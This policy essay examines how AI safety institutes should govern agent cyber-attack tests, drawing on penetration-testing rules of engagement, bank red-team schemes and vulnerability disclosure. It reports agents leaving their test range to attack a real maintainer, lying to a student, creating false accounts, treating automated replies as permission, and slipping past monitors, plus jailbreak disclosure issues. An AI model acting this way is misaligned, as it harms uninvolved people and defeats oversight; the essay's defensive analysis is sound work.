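The main objection to self-governance is that a body that misjudged its own risk should not be the only judge of whether it has fixed the problem. The British government accepts this principle for companies. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it promised to make sure that AI developers were not "marking their own homework" on safety. In October 2026, Butcher reported that Narayan was about to warn that the leading laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves. The Cabinet Office also announced that the government would look at how to identify and report near misses involving AI, so ministers apparently doubt that voluntary disclosure is always enough.

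AISI's defenders can reply that, unlike a company, it sells no model and gains no revenue from a favourable result. It also published an account of the July incident that its critics could use against it. It is not quite the sole judge either, since it answers to a minister, took advice from the NCSC and invited a review by METR. Schneier, who read the prompts closely and found fault with them, still considered AISI "a good group" and criticised the companies more harshly.

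Much of this reply is sound, but it deals with AISI's motives better than with its mistakes. AISI had no commercial reason to leave the connection open in July, but did so anyway. It also has non-commercial interests, including protecting its reputation, keeping its access to models and getting on with its tests. The outside checks are weaker than they appear. Narayan is responsible for AISI's work and lobbied for its access to models, so he has reasons to present it as reliable. The NCSC's support did not amount to a power to refuse a restart. AISI chose METR and was negotiating the scope of the review with it. Schneier's praise in August was for the lessons AISI had drawn, and nobody could yet see how well it had applied them.

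AISI has a good record of correcting itself once it knows something has gone wrong. But bad decisions cannot be caught in time through frank reports, because AISI writes them only after an agent has reached someone outside the test.

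## Position two: agent tests should follow penetration-testing rules of engagement

Penetration testers set the limits of an attack before it begins, in rules of engagement that the target's owner signs. According to the second position, an institute should accept the same obligations as a commercial tester whenever it has an AI agent attack something.

### The argument from consent

Penetration testers use the same techniques as criminals, and differ mainly in having the owner's consent. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) explains that penetration testing often involves "real attacks on real systems and data", and that even experienced testers cannot remove the risk of damage. Rules of engagement give testers permission to do things that the client's own policies normally forbid. Without that permission, the same actions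 could be an offence under computer-misuse law.

Only the owner of a system can give this consent, however useful the test would be to others. Commercial testers also do useful work, but that does not entitle them to attack a company that has not hired them. A government institute may have a stronger public purpose, but its agent poses the same risk to the maintainer of a small program as anyone else's. A commenter on Schneier's article about the July incident asked what gives such organisations the right to conduct cyberattacks on others.

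Rules of engagement have long dealt with accidents as well as deliberate attacks. This counts against two replies AISI could make, that it never decided to attack an outsider and that a document authorising deliberate attacks is the wrong tool for preventing accidents. The template that Scarfone and colleagues supply includes sections on the risks of the test, the criteria for halting it and what the team must do if a procedure harms the network. A tester who strays onto a neighbouring company's server has broken the rules even if it was a mistake.

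Governments already use these documents when they test their own systems. NIST, which houses the American institute, published the guide for federal agencies, but the guide does not cover national security systems. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property and purchasing for the US government, has its own procedure. GSA's *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022) records that staff updated the rules-of-engagement template in 2015 to reflect NIST's recommendations and the growth of cloud computing.

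No government, institute or testers' association appears to have proposed full rules of engagement for AI institutes, so this position extends the existing rules for penetration testers to them. OpenAI has come closest by promising to review outside testers' internet access and the conditions under which they must stop, both of which rules of engagement cover.

### Who has to sign

The client usually signs for its own systems, but it may not own everything it uses. If part of its network sits on another company's equipment, that company must usually consent in writing too, according to Scarfone and colleagues. They also tell testers to check that every public internet address on the target list belongs to the client. At a minimum, the leader of the test team and the client's senior management should sign the final document.

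An arrest in Iowa shows what can happen when the body that authorises a test lacks clear authority over the target. In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the work included authorised physical tests at five locations. On the night of 11 September, De Mercurio and Wynn set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse. They showed their authorisation papers to the deputies who responded. Six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go, according to Diaz (2026) in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*.

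Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had them charged with felony burglary. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard insisted he controlled the courthouse and only he could authorise such work. The client also disputed what it had agreed to. SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* quotes the Judicial Branch as saying it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. The testers therefore faced disputes over who could consent and which methods the consent covered.

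By January 2020 only trespass charges remained, and Coalfire (2020) announced that the county attorney had dismissed them. The testers sued, and on 21 January 2026 the county and Leonard agreed to pay them $600,000. De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but it is not a court ruling and did not decide whether the state's courts could consent to a break-in at a county courthouse.

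Both sides in Iowa were public bodies, so an institute cannot assume that its official status gives it authority over someone else's property, even property belonging to another part of government. AISI's position in July was weaker than Coalfire's, because AISI could authorise an attack on its own range, but nobody with authority over GitHub or the myNetwork project had agreed to anything. The Iowa deputies could also read the testers' papers and telephone their client, while the student who challenged the agent's code received only false denials from the agent.

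### What the rules cover

Commercial testers separate what they may attack from how they may attack it. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* puts the first in the scope and the second in the rules of engagement, and warns that neglecting this preparation can lead to "scope creep" and legal trouble. NIST's template puts both in one document, with a list of permitted systems and an "exclude list" of systems that testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the client cannot risk losing.

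An exclude list works when the client has a known network with a few fragile machines. For an agent with an open internet connection, the list would have to name almost everyone in the world. The rules for an agent test should therefore name what is in scope and forbid everything else. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) includes a sample prompt from a simulated test that lists permitted and forbidden parts of the target network but does not mention the public internet. A human tester would probably take the omission as a prohibition, but some agents do not.

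The rules must specify whether testers may deceive people. Scarfone and colleagues accept social engineering, such as a fake call from the help desk, as a way to test a client's staff, provided nobody uses the results to single out individuals. The client can permit this because the staff work for it and the results help it train them, but it cannot give permission on behalf of a stranger. A cyber range has no staff to train, so an institute has no comparable reason to let an agent deceive real people. If the institute wants to measure an agent's skill at deception, it can simulate the people, as AISI did when it later re-created the incident.

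An institute should use the testing-hours clause in its rules of engagement to limit runs to times when a named person with the power to stop them is on duty. Commercial testers often work at night to avoid disrupting the client's business, but a cyber range has no business operations to disrupt, and the greater danger is an agent running while nobody is watching.

Each side names a main contact and a substitute. The testers also state which addresses their attacks will come from, so that defenders can tell the test from a real intrusion. Scarfone and colleagues expect the testers to meet the client's contact to settle any question about scope that comes up during the test.

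An agent under test may have nobody to ask for permission. In simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, Souly and colleagues found that the agent asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The testing software always replied automatically, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs the agent treated this as permission. These figures come from ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct in early testing, so they do not describe typical behaviour. But such automatic replies are standard in agent tests, including AISI's. An institute could easily change the reply to a refusal, or pause the run until a person answers.

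**Stop conditions.** The rules list the events that halt a test and the people who can restart it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that, after an incident, testers stop work, at least on the affected systems, until they have approval to resume. AISI stopped its runs once it knew about the July attacks, but a stop condition would have stopped them sooner only if something had been checking for it.

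Human testers must record the time, tool, command and target of each step, partly so that the client can distinguish their actions from a real attacker's. An agent's software does this automatically, so the harder task is checking the record in time. Monitors should compare each action with the permitted scope rather than rely on the agent's explanation of what it is doing. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

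**Data.** Test records can contain passwords, personal details and working attack code, so the rules cover encryption, access and eventual destruction. Some clients do not let outside testers keep any data after the final report, but an institute needs to keep its records after an incident because reviewers and affected parties may need them as evidence. In the July case, AISI and Anthropic reached a workable compromise in which a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts and a larger group saw redacted versions.

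**Clean-up and final report.** The rules set out what testers must do with any files they leave on the target. The client then receives a report on the weaknesses the testers found and how to fix them. This assumes that the client owns the systems the testers touched. When an agent strays outside the test environment, the institute is the client but someone else owns the system, so the rules should entitle that owner to a separate account of what the agent did there.

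**Changes.** Testers may depart from the rules only with permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed them. This clause addresses AISI's outdated judgement about open internet access. If the signed rules had named the models under test, adding Mythos 5 would have required a new signature, giving someone a clear occasion to reconsider that judgement.

These clauses need not slow an institute down much. NIST's template is three pages long, and Scarfone and colleagues suggest that organisations keep standard drafts. One signed document could cover all 122 runs of a test like AISI's, and the institute would need a new one only if the model, the range or the network access changed.

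### Who supervises tests on live banks

Rules of engagement are weaker when an institute tests on its own range. In a commercial test, the client can hold the testers to the agreement. AISI was the client, the range's owner and the tester, so it would have been signing an agreement with itself. Scarfone and colleagues warn of a smaller version of this conflict, in which the same person carries out an assessment and is responsible for acting on its findings.

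Financial regulators have dealt with a related risk, that a realistic test attack on a bank's live systems could interrupt payments or damage other firms. The Bank of England has run a testing scheme called CBEST since 2014, and the European Central Bank published a common European framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Both use threat-led testing, in which specialists study who is likely to attack a particular firm and then imitate those attackers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms selected by authorities to undergo such a test, normally at least every three years. The ECB updated TIBER-EU in 2025 to match the new law.

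A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from the bank's defenders. Under the EU rules, the financial authority validates the scope before the attack begins, and its own test managers stay in contact with the control team throughout. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens to damage data or disrupt the bank, its suppliers or the wider financial sector. Afterwards, the authority issues an attestation that the test met the requirements.

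An institute could copy the control team by an internal decision. It would give a few people outside the evaluation team access to live monitoring and the power to stop a run without asking the researchers who want the result. The institute could not create the outside authority by internal decision. Financial regulators already have legal power over banks, but no outside body has comparable power to approve the scope of an AISI test.

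The schemes also show that strictly supervised tests can be realistic. Bank tests attack live systems, and the defenders do not know that the attackers have permission. But the bank has agreed to the risk and must secure the participation of any technology supplier whose systems are in scope. The schemes therefore offer no precedent for realistic attacks on people who have not consented.

### Draft rules for the July test

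The table below applies the clauses to AISI's test. Each draft rule pairs an instruction with a technical measure where one is available. The last column gives a judgment on whether the rule would have changed the outcome, based on what AISI and others have published about the incident.

| Clause | Draft rule | Would it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Agents may act only on systems whose owners have consented in writing. AISI consents for the range. No other owner has consented. | Only if the network enforced it |
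| Scope | Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope. The network blocks all outside traffic except downloads from an approved list. | **Yes.** The agents could not have opened accounts, submitted code or sent files |
| Methods | Agents may not contact, deceive or impersonate any real person. The sandbox has no access to email, file transfer or account registration. | **Yes**, through the technical measure. The instruction alone might have reduced the deception |
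| Task check | A second person confirms before the start that each prompt matches its range. An agent may finish by reporting that it found no permitted route. | **Partly.** It would have caught the wrong prompt, but some agents with the right prompt also misbehaved |
| Hours | Runs take place only while a named person is on duty with the power to stop them. | **Probably shorter**, if that person also had live alerts |
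| Contacts | Permitted traffic leaves from registered addresses with a contact who answers at all hours. | **No**, but outsiders could have traced the activity to AISI and reported it |
| Stop conditions | Any attempt to create an account, upload a file or use Tor halts the run automatically. Only the signatory may restart it. | **Yes.** It would have ended the worst run near its start |
| Logging | Software compares every action with the scope as the run proceeds. | **Yes**, together with the stop conditions. AISI already kept the transcripts |
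| Data | AISI keeps all records after an incident and limits access to personal data and passwords. | **No** |
| Clean-up and report | AISI lists and removes everything an agent leaves outside the range, and sends each affected owner an account. | **No**, but it would have made the repair more dependable |
| Changes | This approval covers only the named models. A more capable model needs a new signature. | **Possibly**, if the signatory had reconsidered the open connection |

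The most effective clauses are those that AISI could have built into its network and monitoring. The scope rule would have dealt with very different kinds of misconduct, including the false identities on GitHub and the internet service accounts that GPT-5.6 Sol registered, without anyone having to predict those actions. The stop conditions are a backup in case the filter has a gap.

The judgements in the table assume that the measures would have worked. AISI's agents had an open connection in July, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to a filter. They might have looked for another route inside the range, given up or attacked the filter itself. A filter would have added a barrier where there was none, but its strength would still have needed testing.

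The task check deserves more attention than commercial testers would usually give it. A human tester who finds no way in can report that, and the client will regard it as good news, but AISI's agents could succeed only by finding the protected data. Anthropic has since added a misconfigured challenge with no solution within scope to its pre-release tests, to see what its models do when they cannot succeed within the rules.

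### When an agent misreads its scope

A human tester who ignores the rules can lose a client or a career or, in a serious case, go to prison. An agent signs no agreement and has none of these reasons to be careful. It may also misapply the rules. A rule against attacking outsiders cannot protect people whom an agent mistakes for part of the exercise, as happened in July.

AISI's later experiments suggest that giving an agent the facts may not be enough to correct this mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues used a simulated internet to rerun Mythos 5 from the moment before it submitted the malicious code. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and the researchers edited the summary Mythos 5 resumed from, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Even with all 16, the agent continued the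 attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly in the same circumstances, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", the agent continued in 3 of 25 samples. Souly and colleagues found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra. Adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to its instructions reduced the most severe attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This result is harder to interpret because GPT-6 Astra often suspected that its environment was simulated. Still, institutes have good reason to include a clear written limit, since both experiments support it and it takes little effort to add.

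Järviniemi and colleagues report that the original summaries from July used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the environment. An agent that resumes from such a summary treats the mistake as established fact. Testers could reduce this risk by inserting the exact text of the scope clause into every new summary.

Mythos 5 also used an ethical rule to justify the attack. It reasoned that a legitimate exercise would never require anyone to attack an uninvolved person, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. The researchers classed this reasoning as circular because it assumed that the attack was part of the task. The case suggests that a list of permitted addresses may be more useful than general language about responsible conduct.

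A written limit that usually works is inadequate for a test with many runs. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking the rule in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 122 runs is 1 − 0.99^122, or about 71%. The failure rates in AISI's experiments were above 1%, although the researchers deliberately chose situations likely to provoke an attack.

Technical limits answer the objection because they do not depend on what the agent believes. An agent may be convinced that a real project is part of the range, but it cannot submit code to the project if the network blocks the upload. Järviniemi and colleagues found some evidence that such obstacles matter more for some models than for others. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%. When they did not attack, Opus 5 mostly cited the scope or the possible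 harm, while Mythos 5 more often cited practical barriers, such as being unable to create an account.

The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July show the danger of relying on the written half alone. According to *AI Safety* (2026), testers told the agents that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. Such a false assurance may be worse than saying nothing, because an agent that trusts it has reason to treat every real website as simulated. Before each test, someone should confirm that the network matches the description in the prompt.

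Technical limits can fail too, through a settings error or a flaw the agent discovers, so the draft rules add automatic stop conditions and a person on duty. The rules of engagement would bind the institute, whose staff must turn each clause into a working control before the run starts. If an agent then misreads its scope and reaches an outsider, the institute has broken the rules, and the agent's mistake does not excuse it.

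This regime helps much less when an agent stays within scope and finds a zero-day in ordinary commercial software on the range. Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to report a critical weakness immediately to the person named in the rules, who normally works for the client. In an institute's test, that person would be a colleague of the testers. The software's maker and its other users are not parties to the rules of engagement, so the rules alone would not require the institute to tell them.

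## Position three: flaws that agents find should go to those who can fix them

Rules of engagement don't cover the case where an agent stays within scope but gets through the range by exploiting a zero-day in real software. Under the third position, the institute must tell whoever can fix that software. Its default should be coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the flaw is reported privately to the maker and made public after a fix or a deadline.

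CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to the finder repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988.

### Why the maker should hear by default

An institute cannot protect the users of someone else's program. It could keep a flaw secret and hope that nobody else finds it, which was reasonable for a long time. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) cites research by the think tank RAND, which found that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery.

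AI has made it riskier to bet that nobody else will find a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that independent discoveries of the same bug are now more common. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives the same reason for a policy change at Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters. Neither gives a rate, so the size of the change is unknown. But an institute has more reason than most finders to expect rediscovery, because its own test has just shown that a particular model can find the flaw. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so by autumn anyone with a downloaded model could find a flaw that an institute's agent found in January.

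Nobody outside the institutes knows how often their agents find zero-days. The agents probably find some, since realistic ranges run ordinary software. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lists flaws that Claude models found in the nginx web server, the PostgreSQL database and the Linux kernel. It also lists flaws in runc and Firecracker, two programs that isolate software from the computer it runs on. Testers build sandboxes from such programs, so an institute that found a flaw in one would need the fix for its own safety and should suspend any test that depended on the program.

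Institutes also have reasons to keep flaws secret other than espionage and policing. An unpublished flaw makes a very good test item because its solution can't be in any model's training data. And if an unreleased model found the flaw, a public report might reveal what the model can do before its developer is ready. The institute can address that concern by leaving the model's name out of the report. Losing a test item does matter, but much less than leaving a program's users exposed. A written default is useful because those users have no say in the testers' decision.

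### From the finding to the credit

Two international standards describe how a product's maker should handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the maker receives reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work in between, which includes verifying the report, developing a fix, releasing it and following up. Neither covers what an institute should do with a flaw it finds in another organisation's product, so the institute needs its own policy for reporting such flaws.

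The first step, the **finding**, is easy to miss on a cyber range unless someone reads the agent's trajectory, because the score does not show whether the agent used the weakness the designers planted or a new one.

The next step is **validation**, in which a human researcher repeats the attack on a clean copy of the current version, checks whether the flaw is already public and judges how serious it is. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 94.2% as real. That figure slightly overstates the models' performance because it includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

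The institute then sends the maker a private report. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to labelling AI-originated reports and, where it can see the source code, to including any candidate fix its tools produce. An institute should add the planned publication date and leave out the rest of the trajectory, which may contain other attack techniques the maker doesn't need to see.

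The maker sends an **acknowledgement** that it has the report, then verifies the flaw and develops a **fix**. Both sides keep the details secret under an **embargo** until the fix is ready. **Publication** normally means issuing an advisory with a CVE number, a public identifier for the flaw.

The last step is to credit whoever reported the flaw. CERT/CC names the reporter unless the reporter asks it not to. Independent researchers build careers on these credits. An institute doesn't need the recognition, but the credit would create a public record that a government test had found the flaw. Outsiders could use these records to count how many flaws the institute reports.

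### When the maker is silent or many makers are affected

Some makers never answer reports of flaws. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* suggests that the reporter then ask CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and reach the maker, and starts planning publication 45 days after its first attempt at contact. A maker therefore cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely by ignoring its email. But CERT/CC sometimes declines valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy, so an institute's policy must also cover what happens if no coordinator takes the case.

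A flaw in a shared component is harder to handle, because dozens of companies may have built it into their products. They all need time to update, but each extra person told about the flaw might leak it. The two most experienced organisations in the field disagree about what to do. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC shares the details early with trusted parties who can contribute to a solution. These often include makers whose products turn out to be unaffected, and sometimes operators of critical infrastructure. If it is unclear which maker should assign the CVE number, CERT/CC can assign it.

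By default, Google Project Zero (2019) refuses requests to share its reports with third parties. The team had seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Willis (2025) announced a trial of a different approach. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publish the maker's name, the product, the report date and the deadline, with no technical details. Companies that used the product would then know to expect a fix.

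Willis argued that this notice would not help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. This is convincing for something as large as an operating system, but less so for a small library, now that an attacker can have a model search the code cheaply. An institute could reasonably give early public notice for large products and let a coordinator warn companies privately about small ones.

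### How long the maker should have

CERT/CC publishes flaws after 45 days whether or not a fix exists, with exceptions for those that are especially serious or trivial, or that require changes to an established standard. It considers 45 days already a tough deadline for a large organisation.

From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero allowed 90 days for a fix and withheld the details for another 30 days if the fix arrived in time. The team had let makers set the schedule for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months. Deadlines seem to have helped. Of 1,927 flaws reported between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. Only 60 became public without a fix. These figures may not apply to small projects, because Project Zero has often reported to large companies with their own security staff.

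On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the maker had fixed it. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and has no time to negotiate over each one. The deadline is 90 days for now, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has also stopped allowing an extra 30 days after a fix, because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its fix almost at once.

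Anthropic shortened its own terms three days later. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, makers will have 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise. Both organisations set a target of seven days when attackers are already using a flaw.

EU law now also covers that last situation, but it puts the duty on the manufacturer. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any "actively exploited" flaw in a product they sell in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*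 (2026) adds that organisations acting as stewards of open-source software have the same duty to the extent that they help develop the product.

An attack inside a sealed range does not seem to start the 24-hour clock. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Act's definition, which requires reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has abused the flaw in a system without its owner's permission. The institute owns the range and has given permission. If an agent used the same flaw on a stranger's server, it would lack permission, but it is debatable whether a government's test agent is a malicious actor. In any case, the institute should tell the maker about the attack and let the maker decide whether it has to report.

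| Policy | Ordinary flaw | Flaw under attack | Wait after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Sooner, case by case | None specified |
| Google Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 7 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero's new policy, from Silvanovich | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | 7 days, under Google's general policy | None |
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | 7 days | 45 days |
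| Anthropic, reports made from January 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | 7 days | 30 days |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No publication deadline | Maker warns authorities within 24 hours | Final report to authorities within 14 days |

An institute adopting a policy today would do best to start with the 30-day deadline for serious flaws, because its agents use the same models that led Anthropic and Google to shorten their deadlines. It would still need an exception for equipment that owners cannot update quickly, such as the industrial control systems that AISI's second range simulates. In such cases, Anthropic agrees a separate timetable with the maker.

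### More flaws than people can fix

According to Anthropic's dashboard, its models had identified 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software in the year to 2 November 2026. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and, to Anthropic's knowledge, fixed 629 flaws, about one in eight of those reported. Many of the reports were recent, so this is not a final success rate. Still, the figures show backlogs in both checking and fixing. Anthropic can send only as many reports as humans can check, and the people who receive them may be volunteers with other jobs.

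Anthropic tries to limit the burden on maintainers. It contacts a project to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a large batch of reports, and it usually accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Even so, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

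Anthropic has also struggled to keep to its own deadlines. Within weeks of the dashboard's launch, the security company VulnCheck complained that ten findings were still secret after the 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had still not published some serious flaws after more than 90 days, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to the maintainers, but a deadline puts little pressure on anyone if the finder can quietly let it pass.

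The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams from nine public organisations, working with specialists from AISI and the NCSC, used AI to search the government's published code for flaws. They made 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in model usage, about £32 each, excluding staff time. One flaw would have let an outsider run commands on a system supporting a key digital service by posting a specially written comment. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

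Here too, the agents produced candidates much faster than people could check them. But the government was responsible for both the search and the repairs, an advantage that CVD lacks. It had a central monitoring service, which volunteer maintainers do not have. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Narayan as saying that this service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight.

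Short deadlines could make matters worse for these volunteers. Some makers warned Project Zero that they would fix its bugs ahead of more serious ones, and that those who could not meet a deadline might stop trying. This is a good argument against sending thousands of reports with a 30-day limit. The argument is weaker against an institute, which would find zero-days as a by-product of its tests and probably have only a few to report. An institute with AISI's budget could also write and test a fix for each one.

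### No published policy at AISI

AISI does not appear to have published a policy for the flaws its agents find. In late October 2026, its publications list included evaluations, software tools and the July incident report, but no title indicated a disclosure policy of this kind. AISI may have an internal procedure, and its work on the government exercises shows that it has the expertise. But software makers cannot know what to expect from an unpublished procedure, and outsiders cannot check whether AISI follows it.

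The developers whose models AISI tests are ahead of it in this respect. Anthropic has its policy, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws in other people's software, including those OpenAI finds with AI agents.

AISI could also copy the ledger on Anthropic's dashboard. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once the details are public, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. An institute's ledger would show how many flaws it was holding and for how long. That would be especially valuable for a government body, since the government might want to keep a flaw secret for its own use.

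### A file-transfer flaw, day by day

Suppose an agent in a sealed range breaks into a server through a zero-day in an open-source library that many programs use to transfer files. The case is realistic, since Anthropic's list includes a high-severity flaw in libssh2, a library of this type. A malicious server could use that flaw to make the connecting program free the same memory twice. Suppose also that the institute has adopted Anthropic's terms for 2027.

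**Day 0.** A tester sees that the agent reached the server by a route the range's designers had not planned. The team stops the run, saves the trajectory and restricts access to it because it contains a working attack. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer may also have a copy, so the institute asks the developer to restrict access too.

On day 1, a researcher reproduces the attack on the latest version of the library, finds no public record of the flaw, and rates it high severity. The institute adds a hash to its ledger and checks whether its own systems use the library.

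On day 2, the institute sends the maintainers a private report with a suggested fix. In the report, the institute says that an AI agent found the flaw and that publication will follow in 30 days, on day 32.

On day 5, one of the library's two volunteer maintainers confirms the flaw but says the suggested fix would break older programs. The institute lends him an engineer to help write a better one.

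**Day 9.** Project Zero, under its 2025 trial, would already have announced that the library had an unfixed flaw. The institute makes no announcement because the library is small enough for an attacker to find the flaw quickly. It asks CERT/CC to warn the companies that build the library into their products.

On day 20, the maintainers release the fix with an advisory and a CVE number. Anyone can compare the old code with the new, so the institute assumes that attackers will understand the flaw within hours. It publicises the advisory the same day, and the companies that CERT/CC warned start sending updates they have already prepared.

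On day 50, thirty days after the fix, the institute publishes the full technical details. Readers can check them against the hash from day 1, and the advisory credits the institute.

If nobody had replied after 15 days, the institute would turn to CERT/CC on day 17. If CERT/CC tried to contact the maintainers that day, its 45 days would run until day 62, a month after the deadline in the institute's report. The two organisations would have to agree on one date, or the maintainers could reasonably assume that the later one applied. If the maintainers had replied but needed more time, the institute could extend its deadline by 14 days, to day 46.

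An attack would shorten the timeline. If a company discovered on day 10 that criminals were using the flaw, the institute would aim for a fix or workaround and publication by day 17. Any manufacturer with an affected product on the EU market would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of the attacks.

The 30 days between the fix and the full details are the most debatable part of this schedule. Project Zero no longer allows such a wait, because it thinks a flaw is no longer really secret once a fix is out. Anthropic keeps one so that users can update before detailed instructions for an attack are public. For an open-source library, Project Zero is probably right about skilled attackers, but detailed instructions would still help less skilled ones. On day 20, the institute can give defenders what they need to detect an attack and withhold the instructions for carrying it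 out.

### Why safeguard flaws do not fit as well

AISI has done more public work on flaws in the safeguards of AI models than on flaws in ordinary software. The main example is *From bugs to bypasses*, a post AISI wrote with the NCSC in September 2025. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, explains that the two bodies applied the NCSC's existing guidance on software flaws to programmes that offer bounties for reports and programmes that only provide a channel for disclosure.

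The advice is for developers who receive reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists its main points. A developer should define what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders to look for more, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. AISI and the NCSC warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They left open how to judge how severe a flaw is without knowing where the model will be used, and how public the programmes should be.

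The first difference between AI flaws and software bugs is in validation. An attack on a particular version of a program will usually work again under the same conditions, but a prompt that gets past a model's refusals may work only three times in ten. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that reports include statistics on how often the unwanted output appears.

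Fixes are also less definite for models than for ordinary software. A programmer can often remove a bug by correcting a few lines of code, but a developer who trains a model to refuse a certain prompt, or adds a filter, may find that a reworded version still works. This makes it hard to decide when the embargo should end, because nobody can show that the flaw is gone.

The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argued in May 2026 that universal jailbreaks are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs" (*Policy Pulse* (2026)). They resemble flaws in a shared library, except that no single maintainer can fix them for everyone. Competing developers each have to find their own remedy.

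Reporting a flaw to an AI company can be difficult. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) said that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. AISI is better placed than most because it already works directly with the leading developers, but it may have no contact at a smaller company whose model has the same weakness.

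AISI's testers already report safeguard flaws privately to companies, so the first half of coordinated vulnerability disclosure works reasonably well. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper, therefore goes too far in concluding that any attempt to adapt existing disclosure processes to AI security is "doomed to fail", partly because it can be unclear who owns a vulnerability. The weak point is publishing the full details automatically on a fixed date. For safeguard flaws, an institute could instead announce on a fixed date that it has found a flaw, how serious it is and which developers it has told, and release the working prompt only after retesting the developers' fixes.

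Even this would do little for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can protect all its users at once, but no company can change copies that people have already downloaded. The prompt would keep working against those copies however long the institute waited.

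## Position four: government should weigh disclosure against security uses

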